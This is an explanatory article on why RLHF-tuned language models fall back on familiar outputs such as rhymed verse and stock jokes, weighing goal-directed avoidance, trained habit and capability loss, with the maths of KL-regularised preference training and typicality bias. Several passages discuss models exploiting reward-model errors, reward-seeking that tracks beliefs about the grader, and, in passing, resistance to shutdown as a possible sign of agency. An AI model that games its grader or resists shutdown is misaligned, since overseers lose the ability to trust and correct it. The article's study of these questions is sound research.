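# Whether RLHF-tuned language models avoid outputs they are unsure of, and how to tell this from lost ability

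## What is the claim, and what else could explain the same behaviour?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the text so far. Most people use tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and to give the kind of answer human raters prefer. The best-known method of training for raters' approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Tuned models tend to repeat themselves, and they often fall back on a familiar form when a user has asked for another. ChatGPT, for example, has rhymed when asked for unrhymed verse. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) asked two models from different developers for a haiku about incarceration. One began "Cold stone walls confine" and the other "Cold steel walls confine".

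The claim is that a tuned model keeps to familiar text because it has learned to estimate internally which continuations risk a low score, and to avoid them. Other explanations fit the same transcripts. Training may only have made familiar text more probable, tuning may have damaged the model's ability to write differently, or the model may never have had that ability.

### From base model to tuned model

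A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a base model and a tuned model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a remark about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, the tuned model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

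The program writes by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 to about 67% and 33%. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always takes the most probable token.

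Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are: $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. Four equally likely words have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, entropy drops to about 0.24 bits, and repeated sampling will return the same word almost every time.

Instruction tuning is usually the next step after pretraining. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only on examples of requests followed by good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. RLHF then aims to improve the quality of the answers. Later work followed the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

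Their contractors, about 40 people, first wrote model answers for the instruction tuning. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairwise comparisons. From these the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training fits the scores so that the gap between two of them gives the log-odds of a human preference:

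$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A score gap of 1 means that a labeller would choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The score summarises the tastes of labellers who agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

In the optimisation stage the model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Reward alone would be a poor target. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model may come to exploit the reward model's errors, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

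$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and $\beta$ is the weight on that divergence. For each token, the penalty is roughly $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability between the two models. Raising a token from 10% to 90% adds about $2.2\beta$ to the penalty, which is worthwhile only if the response's score rises enough to offset it. Ouyang and colleagues measured drift from the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty tied InstructGPT to the original base model only indirectly.

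According to Lambert, instruction tuning trains the model to imitate specific text one token at a time, while RLHF scores whole responses and lowers the probability of the kinds that score badly. An RLHF-tuned model can therefore produce fewer risky responses simply because training made them less likely.

Newer methods include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program to check answers in areas such as mathematics. We call whatever does the scoring the "grader".

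### Mode collapse

Researchers say a model has undergone mode collapse when its outputs have narrowed to a few favoured ones. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* treats this as a side effect of RLHF and similar training, and lists among its symptoms a uniform prose style, poor random numbers and a temperature setting that no longer has any effect. Taken literally, the last symptom is overstated, because a higher temperature always flattens a distribution somewhat, though the effect can be tiny. If a token has a probability of 99.9% and there is only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 lowers that probability to about 99.3%.

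Matthews and Hamilton recently measured the phenomenon in over 1.1 million English poems, which they collected from 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) across 15 forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral family opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs, between 100 and 200 pairs per model, made up 31 to 50% of all the rhymes counted. The figure was about 12% in a collection of published human poems, but that collection has only 1,442 poems, so the comparison is rough.

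Yet each model also rhymed thousands of distinct words, from 3,794 for the least varied to 6,929 for the most. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning that they can produce diverse verse but avoid doing so. The counts are much stronger evidence of the ability than of the avoidance, because habit could skew the distribution just as avoidance could. All 16 models were tuned, so the study cannot show how much of the skew came from tuning.

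*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved output diversity but DPO, a preference optimisation method, reduced it. After tuning, for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, repeated answers were all grouped as having the same meaning. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce outputs more varied than the human text they should match, so the narrowing is not universal.

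### Three things "unsure" can mean

The idea that a model avoids what it is unsure of conflates three quantities. Next-token confidence is the probability the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. Answer confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. Expected reward is the average score the grader would give an output or a kind of output.

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is Syd". The next token is almost certainly "ney", so the model's next-token confidence is close to 1, even though the capital is Canberra. Asked separately whether the answer is right, the same model might give a probability of 30%. The answer's score depends on the rater, and a rater who also thinks the capital is Sydney will score it well.

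Next-token confidence and answer confidence can differ in either direction. A model that is sure Australia's capital is Canberra may still split its probability between opening with "Canberra", "The" and "It", so its next-token confidence is low while its answer confidence is high. A model that gives a statement an 80% chance of being true may have learned from its raters to reply "Probably" every time, which makes its next word nearly certain although its answer confidence is only moderate.

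Mode collapse, whatever its cause, raises next-token confidence more or less by definition. A tuned model's high confidence in its own text is therefore not evidence that it avoids outputs it is unsure of. The avoidance claim is stronger because it requires an estimate of expected reward inside the model, or some stand-in for one, that influences which words the model picks.

### Four explanations

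Under the goal-directed avoidance explanation, the model represents some outputs as risky and chooses its text to avoid them. Reward-seeking is a closely related explanation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. The paper adds that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. A model could also avoid outputs without any notion of a grader, if it represented only that a certain kind of verse tends to come out badly.

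*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways, both conjectural, that RLHF could produce something of this sort. First, a base model has to predict people who pursue goals, so it contains mechanisms for modelling that pursuit, and further training could repurpose them to choose the model's own outputs. Second, the text that raters like might be so complicated to describe in full that training more easily finds a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward.

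The trained-habit explanation is that training made familiar outputs more probable without the model representing risk or reward. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more developed version, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that a tuned model still predicts text, but only the kind that scores well. They consider it plausible but uncertain, and explain why it is hard to test from behaviour alone. Questioning a tuned model might reveal signs of agency, such as resistance to being shut down, but a model that was only predicting what an agent-like character would say would show the same signs. They suggest comparing the model with people. A model much more agent-like than a human is probably doing more than predicting one, though it could still be predicting an unusually single-minded character.

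Capability loss would mean that tuning damaged an ability the base model had. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores on some public language tests fell below GPT-3's during RLHF. Mixing pretraining updates into the optimisation greatly reduced these drops, and labellers liked the results as much as before. Tuning can therefore lower performance, but a lower score alone doesn't show whether the model lost an ability or just stopped using it.

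The behaviour could also come from missing capability, meaning that neither the base model nor the tuned model ever had the ability. Rhyme once seemed a likely example. Tokens do not line up with sounds or syllables, and early researchers suspected that this kept models from rhyming competently. Matthews and Hamilton began with the same doubt, but their counts remove much of it for current models.

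These explanations can combine. Suppose a base model writes poor free verse. Raters mark it down, and optimisation shifts probability towards rhymed quatrains. The tuned model then writes quatrains out of habit, but the habit formed because the base model lacked a capability. The same low marks could instead teach the model to represent free verse as risky. Reward-seeking also comes in degrees, and Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a given kind of input, so one model might avoid risk in coding tasks and follow habit in poems.

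### What each explanation predicts

The table takes each explanation on its own and assumes that the familiar form is one the model writes well.

| Test | Goal-directed avoidance | Trained habit | Capability loss | Missing capability | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the text off course by inserting unfamiliar words | Returns to the familiar form, most strongly where the new text looks risky | Returns to the familiar form, whatever the risk | Tuned model continues poorly, base model well | Both models continue poorly | Avoidance and habit (a return); loss and missing capability, if one tests only the tuned model |
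| Elicit the ability with prompts, examples, repeated sampling or brief training | Ability appears | Ability appears | Tuned model fails, base model succeeds | Both models fail | Avoidance and habit |
| Offer a way to decline, at a stated cost | Declines where it expects low scores, and less often as the cost rises | Declines only where training made declining familiar; cost has no effect | Fails when it tries; cost has no effect | Fails when it tries; cost has no effect | Habit, loss and missing capability (no effect of cost) |
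| Change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards | Avoids different outputs, in line with the new belief | No systematic change | Ability stays absent | Ability stays absent | Habit, loss and missing capability (no shift towards the new belief) |

Elicitation is good at showing whether an ability is unused or absent, but it cannot show whether an unused ability reflects avoidance or habit. If it involves further training, that training may also teach the ability it was supposed to uncover. Lambert notes that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. Success through a prompt alone is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

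The most direct way to separate avoidance from habit is to change what the model believes about reward. A null result would not rule out avoidance entirely, because a model might avoid verse it represents as bad without considering a grader, and it would then have no reason to respond to new information about the grader. A change in behaviour can also mislead, because documents about a subject can shift behaviour just by making that subject more salient. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of a model on invented documents that attribute opposite preferences to the grader, and compare the copies with each other instead of with the original model. They suspect that salience affected their own experiments on honesty, where both sets of documents made an early version of the model break fewer promises.

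## Why did ChatGPT rhyme when asked not to?

The avoidance explanation comes largely from one failure of ChatGPT. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, gave it the prompt "write a non-rhyming poem" every week for about a year. Each time it produced rhyming four-line stanzas or a ballad. When he complained, it rhymed again, even after correctly identifying which of its words rhymed. It still did this when it ran on GPT-4, a stronger model.

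Gwern's tests were informal, but a larger study found the same tendency to rhyme. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 24 forms and styles, with about 3,700 poems from two poetry websites. Around 90% of the models' poems had at least one end rhyme, against 65% of the human ones. A single rhyme can be an accident, so the share of rhymed lines is a better measure. It was 64 to 65% for the models and 29% for the human poets. GPT-4 once responded to a request for a limerick with five quatrains of rhyming couplets. Yet both models usually got the length of a sonnet or a sestina right, so they were not simply ignoring instructions about form.

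### Gwern's explanation

GPT-4 and similar models read text as tokens, which don't show how words sound. The tokens are built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters (strictly, bytes), merges the pair that most often appears side by side in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words such as "white" and "night" end up with tokens of their own. The model receives each as an arbitrary number, say 2,910 and 7,324, so it can't tell from the numbers that the words rhyme. It can still learn that they do, because poems often put them at the ends of neighbouring lines. But it has to learn this pair by pair, and it has few examples of a rarer rhyme such as "trilobite".

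A model could therefore have memorised many rhymes without learning a rule for rhyme, and Gwern thinks this was true of ChatGPT. He says raters probably preferred rhyming poems, because anyone can see whether a ballad rhymes, while free verse is harder to judge and fewer people enjoy it. The reward model trained on their choices also takes tokens as input, and it would have given high scores to the rhymes it could detect.

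Up to this point the account needs no goal inside the model. Gwern adds one. He writes that the tuned model is "afraid" of bad ratings and keeps acting to get back to "safe" regions of poetry, where it is sure of what it is doing. Every token is another chance to steer, so a longer poem should drift further towards rhyme. In a later essay, *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, he commits himself to less, and calls the cause "likely an interaction of BPEs with RLHF and/or rater biases". (BPEs are byte-pair encodings.)

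Tokenisation only partly explains why ChatGPT rhymed when asked not to. A model with no grasp of sound should rhyme badly and should find it easy to write a poem that doesn't rhyme, because lines that end in words chosen without regard to sound seldom rhyme. In Gwern's theory, tokenisation is a reason for the model to be unsure outside the rhymes it has memorised.

A competent rater would mark down a rhyming poem if the user had forbidden rhyme, so a model that predicted its ratings well and tried to avoid bad ones should not have rhymed. Gwern's account, that ChatGPT rhymed to avoid bad ratings, can still hold if the reward model did not reliably detect when a poem broke the instruction, because rhymed verse would then have kept its high score. But training with such a reward model would also have reinforced rhyming directly, so the habit could have formed without any avoidance of bad ratings.

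Some evidence suggests that readers like this kind of verse. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the sounds of Chinese, cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which people rated GPT-3.5's poems above human ones on qualities such as rhythm. Those readers were not OpenAI's labellers, whose instructions the company has not disclosed. Gwern at first thought it unlikely that labellers had marked down all unrhymed poetry. He became less sure after a public argument over "delve", a word ChatGPT used often, which he came to suspect reflected the labellers' own English. If labellers did mark down unrhymed poetry, their preference would explain at least some of the rhyming, and avoidance would explain less of it.

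In the same discussions, another participant remarked that Anthropic's Claude did not lapse into rhyme, or did so much more subtly. Like ChatGPT, Claude reads tokens and was trained by reinforcement learning, but some of its feedback came from a model applying written principles. Gwern took this difference in rhyming as support for his account of the raters, since nothing in such principles favours rhyme. If the remark was right, tokens and reinforcement learning were not enough to produce the habit, and the difference came from what the feedback rewarded.

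### How much do tokens hide?

*ByGPT5* (2022) describes a poetry model that reads text without byte-pair tokens. In a small comparison with the newly released ChatGPT, both models wrote quatrains to a set rhyme scheme, such as ABAB, and a program rated which of two poems followed its scheme better. ChatGPT's poem was rated better in only 15% of cases. ChatGPT did rhyme, but in arbitrary places, even when the prompt contained examples. The result doesn't show whether tokenisation caused the difference, because ByGPT5 was also built specifically to follow poetic constraints. It does suggest that early ChatGPT had poor control over where it rhymed, and a model with that problem might also fail to avoid rhyme when asked.

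Later models still have trouble recognising rhyme. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026), three language models marked the rhymes in poems in seven languages, and none did as well as a dedicated rhyme-finding program in any language. They sometimes applied a common rhyme scheme to a poem that followed a rarer one, and so paired "freak" with "poem". Models that write rhymed verse well can therefore be poor at finding the rhymes in other people's poems.

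Matthews and Hamilton counted between 9,817 and 20,077 distinct rhyming pairs per model, even when they accepted only rhymes at most two lines apart. The number of rhyming words rose with model size, with a correlation of about 0.77. The memorised pairs Gwern describes could produce those counts if the memory is large, but so could some working knowledge of sound. In either case, a model would have many rhymes available and no obvious need to rely on a few safe pairs.

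### The weaker model that did not rhyme

One participant in the discussion replied to Gwern that the model failed because it lacked intelligence. GPT models made similar mistakes when asked for a sequence of 20 words with an exact pattern of repetitions, which they could check but not produce. Perhaps the training data held so many rhyming poems, or the model gave so much weight to the word "poem", that it overlooked "non-rhyming". The same participant later suggested that tuning had damaged whatever part of the model had previously got this right, which is the capability-loss explanation.

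Gwern compared GPT-4 with davinci-002, a much weaker OpenAI model that the company says it did not train to follow instructions. He gave davinci-002 the line "Below is a non-rhyming poem in free verse," and the first result was a clumsy poem called "PIZZA" that did not rhyme. When he gave GPT-4 the same line and title, it wrote five quatrains. The first has only the weak rhyme of "artistry" with "creativity", but all four lines of the last one rhyme ("meal", "real", "appeal", "zeal"). He argued that since the weaker model could write a poem without rhyme, GPT-4 did not rhyme for lack of intelligence.

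The comparison alone is not enough to support that conclusion. It consists of one poem from each model, although Gwern had seen GPT-4 fail many times before. The models also differ in size, age and training data, and GPT-4 had gone through instruction tuning as well as RLHF. The models got the same prompt but had different tasks, because davinci-002 was continuing a document while ChatGPT was answering a message. Gwern could only hope that davinci-002 resembled the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

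There is also no sign that davinci-002 was following the instruction. After six lines, its poem turned into a passage about "facilitators" arriving from around the world. A model that seldom rhymes, whatever the prompt, would pass this test without following the instruction. To rule that out, someone would have to ask davinci-002 for a rhyming poem too and see whether it rhymed more. A better test would run both requests many times on the base and tuned versions of a single model.

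ChatGPT's success in naming its own rhymes is also inconclusive, because a model might be able to recognize rhymes without being able to avoid them. It can find a rhyme in a finished poem by comparing two words already on the page, but to avoid rhyming, at the end of every line it has to pass over a word that the preceding lines have made very probable.

Another participant's test is more informative about ability. On 21 February 2024, this person asked GPT-4 whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to a request for a non-rhyming one. GPT-4 answered no, and when the participant then asked for a non-rhyming poem, it wrote one. Asking for the poem in a new conversation without the question first failed, and so did pointing out the mistake and asking for another try. But GPT-4 succeeded after a failure when the participant asked the question, told it only to answer, and then repeated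 the request.

If that result was not luck, GPT-4 had the ability and a prompt was enough to elicit it. It is less clear why the prompt worked. The question was about what counts as a good response, so it may have changed the model's prediction of what a rater would reward. It may also just have repeated the instruction more prominently. Gwern also warned about luck, since ChatGPT was changing from month to month, and he thought one needed about ten poems before drawing any conclusion.

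### Imitations of Whitman

Walt Whitman wrote without rhyme or regular stanzas, so imitating him is a useful test. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5-turbo (the ChatGPT model) and GPT-4 each write 300 poems in his style, with a short summary for each poem to match. Most of the poems were in rhymed quatrains. Telling ChatGPT or GPT-4 in conversation that the stanzas and rhymes were wrong usually made no difference.

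Sawicki and colleagues then put 17 of Whitman's poems into GPT-4's prompt, as many as would fit, each with its summary, and asked for a poem to match a new summary. Only about 25% of the 300 results departed from the structured, rhymed style. They call this part of their work preliminary. The design may have made the task harder, because the new summaries described poems by William Ernest Henley and Christina Rossetti, Victorian poets who usually rhymed. They speculate that GPT-4 did better when a summary was close to Whitman's subjects, but they did not test this.

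When asked for the text of ten Whitman poems, GPT-4 reproduced five almost word for word, so unfamiliarity with his work does not explain its failure. Reproducing them meant writing one unrhymed line after another, which shows that neither the tokens nor the tuning made unrhymed lines impossible. Composing new unrhymed lines may still have been harder than recalling existing ones.

In earlier work, the same group had trained a version of GPT-3 called Curie on Whitman's poetry. To compare it with the prompted models, they trained classifiers to tell imitations from originals, where 50% accuracy would be no better than chance. Accuracy was 61.5% for the trained Curie, 100% for GPT-4 with no examples and 99.5% for GPT-4 with 17 examples. Training therefore let an older, smaller model imitate Whitman more closely than GPT-4 did from a prompt. This does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability,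 because the extra training may have taught Curie the style from scratch. Rhyme was also not the only difference, since about a quarter of GPT-4's poems in the 17-example test were not in the rhymed style and the classifier still identified nearly all of them.

### The same 25 jokes

Gwern explains ChatGPT's stock of jokes in the same way, saying that it tells old jokes because one it has learned is good is safer than a new one. In January 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and a new conversation each time. Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes they received were the same 25. Four of these made up about half of the total, and the most common, about a scarecrow who is outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times.

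A repeated joke is weaker evidence of avoidance than an unwanted rhyme, because the joke does what the user asked. ChatGPT had no record of the other conversations. RLHF also scores each response separately, as Gwern points out, so it does not penalise a model for telling every user the same joke. If one joke scores even slightly better than the rest, optimisation will favour it each time, whether or not the model represents risk.

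When Jentzsch and Kersting gave ChatGPT a topic, it could produce new jokes, but most were poor. One about a physics student who leaves a lab partner because there was "no chemistry" more or less worked, while one about a cat reaching for a snowflake had no punch line. ChatGPT's reliance on the scarecrow joke could therefore be explained either by avoidance of bad ratings or by a poor ability to invent jokes.

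Gwern argues that because tokens don't show how words sound, ChatGPT cannot tell why a pun is funny and treats anything in the form of a joke as a joke. Yet it correctly explained 23 of the study's 25 jokes, including the one about the bicycle that falls over because it is "two-tired". These jokes are common on the web, so it may have learned their explanations there too. When Gwern tried a pun of his own, ChatGPT gave six different explanations, all wrong.

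The evidence gives less support to the claim about form. Jentzsch and Kersting rewrote the 25 jokes as questions and answers without the wordplay or the comic subject, and ChatGPT classified none of them as jokes. But when asked to explain a meaningless pun about a cookie that goes to the gym to get "a-cookie-dized", it invented a reason why the pun was funny.

### Newer models

Gwern estimated that during 2024, ChatGPT went from never writing a non-rhyming poem on request to doing so closer to half the time, though it sometimes seemed to get worse before the next update. He also thought that Google's chatbot Bard, by then running on a Gemini model, might already do it reliably.

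The bias towards rhyme outlasted those updates. Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, analysed over 15,000 AI-generated poems and found rhyming, formally conservative verse more often than in even the most traditional historical periods. The bias persisted when he told the models to avoid traditional forms. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found a milder bias in Czech. On a scale of how well the poems rhymed, modern human poems averaged 0.31 and AI-written ones 1.08. For nonsense verse, where the human poets did rhyme, the averages were almost equal, at 1.53 and 1.54. The AI therefore adjusted its rhyme to the genre, but not enough.

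There appears to be no published count of how often a 2026 model rhymes after a plain request not to. Matthews and Hamilton used poems from recent models but did not check whether they kept to the requested form. No one seems to have repeated the joke experiment on current models either. The nearest parallel is in fiction, where *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that half of the 20,000 stories generated for its experiment contain a lighthouse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, responded to "write a story" with one about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Tokenisation obscures no more about lighthouses than about railway stations, so a model can settle on a favourite without any uncertainty about sound.

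### Which explanations remain

Gwern's rule is that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". By that rule, GPT-4's occasional successes are stronger evidence than its many failures. It wrote without rhyme after a well-placed question, and in about a quarter of the Whitman imitations made with examples. Therefore, neither a missing capability nor a complete loss through tuning can fully explain GPT-4's failures. GPT-4 may still have had weak control over rhyme, as early ChatGPT seems to have had, and tuning may have weakened it further. Only tests of GPT-4's base model could show whether tuning had that effect.

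Trained habit and goal-directed avoidance could both still explain the rhyming, but habit requires fewer assumptions. If raters preferred rhyme and the reward model could not reliably detect when it was unwanted, optimisation would have made rhyme more likely almost everywhere, including where users had forbidden it. Avoidance requires all of this and also an internal estimate of risk, and the poems provide no separate evidence of one.

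To tell Gwern's explanation from mere habit, researchers could take two equally capable models, one that reads byte-pair tokens and one trained to represent how words sound, and tune both with the same scores for the same poems. The second model should rhyme less often if uncertainty about sound drives a model back to rhyme, but both should rhyme about equally often if rhyme is only a habit that the scores instilled.

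## Would preference training favour safe outputs even without a goal?

RLHF can shift a model towards familiar text even if nothing inside the model represents risk. When RLHF includes a drift penalty, we can see how this happens by working out exactly what probability the ideal tuned model would give each response.

### The distribution RLHF aims at

RLHF maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the distribution that does this best:

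$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the ideal tuned model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. The score is $r(x,y)$, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The examples below use the base model as the reference.

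In the derivation, the whole objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the scores, $\beta$ and the reference model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the model matches $\pi^*$.

$Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

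$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that small differences in score therefore become large differences in probability. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 by about 148. If $\beta$ is 0.001, a lead of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which leaves the model with practically one answer.

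The score depends on one prompt and one response, so it doesn't reward variety across conversations. The penalty preserves some variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy plus a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. But together these bonuses pull the model towards the reference distribution, however wide or narrow that is. If the base model told the scarecrow joke 90% of the time, the penalty would favour telling it 90% of the time.

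The same paper proves that the ideal tuned model gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, and describes this as preventing mode collapse. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper claims nearly the opposite. The two results are compatible because a response can have a probability above zero, such as one in a billion, and still almost never appear.

### How a limit of ability can cause a retreat

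The numbers in this example are invented. A base model writes familiar verse with probability 0.1 and unfamiliar verse with probability 0.9. Familiar verse always scores 0.9. Unfamiliar verse scores 1 when it comes out well, which happens 60% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1.

Suppose first that the model cannot tell good unfamiliar verse from bad while writing it. It can write more unfamiliar verse or less, but 40% will always be bad, so the average score of the class is 0.6. The formula then applies to the two classes as wholes:

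- familiar verse: $0.1 \cdot e^{0.9/0.1} = 0.1 \cdot e^{9} \approx 810$
- unfamiliar verse: $0.9 \cdot e^{0.6/0.1} = 0.9 \cdot e^{6} \approx 363$

The tuned model writes familiar verse $810/(810+363)$, or 69%, of the time, up from 10% before tuning.

Now suppose that the model can tell the difference. Training can then make the good unfamiliar poems more probable without the bad ones, and their weights enter the sum separately:

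- familiar verse: still about 810
- unfamiliar verse: $0.9 \cdot (0.6 \cdot e^{10} + 0.4 \cdot e^{0}) \approx 11{,}895$

This model writes familiar verse only 6% of the time. The grader, the penalty and the base model's mix of poems are the same in both cases. Only ability differs, so limited ability is enough to produce the shift to familiar verse.

The size of the effect depends on $\beta$ and the rewards. The limited model would write familiar verse 13% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 98% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.05. If familiar verse earned a reward of only 0.5, less than the average for unfamiliar verse, the share would fall to about 4% at the original $\beta$. A model shifts towards the familiar form only if that form scores better on average than its own attempts at the alternative.

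The model never has to calculate that average. Over many graded poems, attempts at unfamiliar verse earn 0.6 on average and familiar verse earns 0.9, so the training updates gradually shift the parameters towards familiar verse. A model that later writes a quatrain may or may not represent the 40% chance of failure that shaped its habit. The formula gives only the probabilities of outputs, which many internal mechanisms could produce.

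This matters for Gwern's account of ChatGPT's rhymes. Poor control over sound could have lowered the average score of unrhymed verse, and training would then have made rhyme more common even if the model had no goal of avoiding bad ratings. A model trained to represent sound might therefore rhyme less than one that reads byte-pair tokens, even if neither had a goal. Comparing two such models would show whether weak control over sound contributes to the tendency to rhyme, but not whether that tendency is avoidance or a habit that training reinforced because of the weakness.

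The formula also has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a weight for the evidence. Here the base model's probability is the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the weight. Hubinger and colleagues therefore list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, alongside prompting, as a way to condition a predictive model. In practice, training may not reach the ideal distribution.

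### Typicality bias

In the example, familiar verse scored well because the model wrote it reliably. Raters may also prefer familiar text for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in psychology: people tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues model the score as

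$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $u(x,y)$ is how well the response does its task and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Their version also has a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out in the next step. The base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, since a model trained on a vast body of text gives high probability to conventional wording. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum gives

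$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ equals $1+\alpha/\beta$, so any positive $\alpha$ makes it greater than 1. Among equally good responses, only the second factor matters, so the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$ over whole responses. If the base model gives one joke twice the probability of another equally good one, a $\gamma$ of 2 makes it four times as likely, and a $\gamma$ of 5 makes it 32 times as likely.

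Typicality bias can also favour a form that the base model seldom uses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base model has ten stock rhymed poems with a probability of 0.01 each and 9,000 original poems with a probability of 0.0001 each, so it writes a stock poem 10% of the time. With a $\gamma$ of 2, the tuned model writes a stock poem 92% of the time even if its original poems are just as good, because squaring the probabilities shrinks the many small ones far more than the few large ones.

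To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the response with the higher probability under a base model was rated more helpful. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being preferred was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other response than when it was one standard deviation less typical. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

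These figures are evidence of a preference for typical text, but they do not directly measure $\gamma$ in any deployed model. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, and a base model may assign clear prose a higher probability, so part of the measured bias could be a sensible preference for better writing. HelpSteer contains an assistant's answers to users, so the result does not show that raters prefer familiar poems.

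The study also covers four other preference datasets and five base models. The base models assigned higher probability to the preferred response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These results are weaker evidence about human taste because most of the datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of them.

Collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, a reward model that estimated raters' preferences perfectly would also reproduce their taste for conventional responses.

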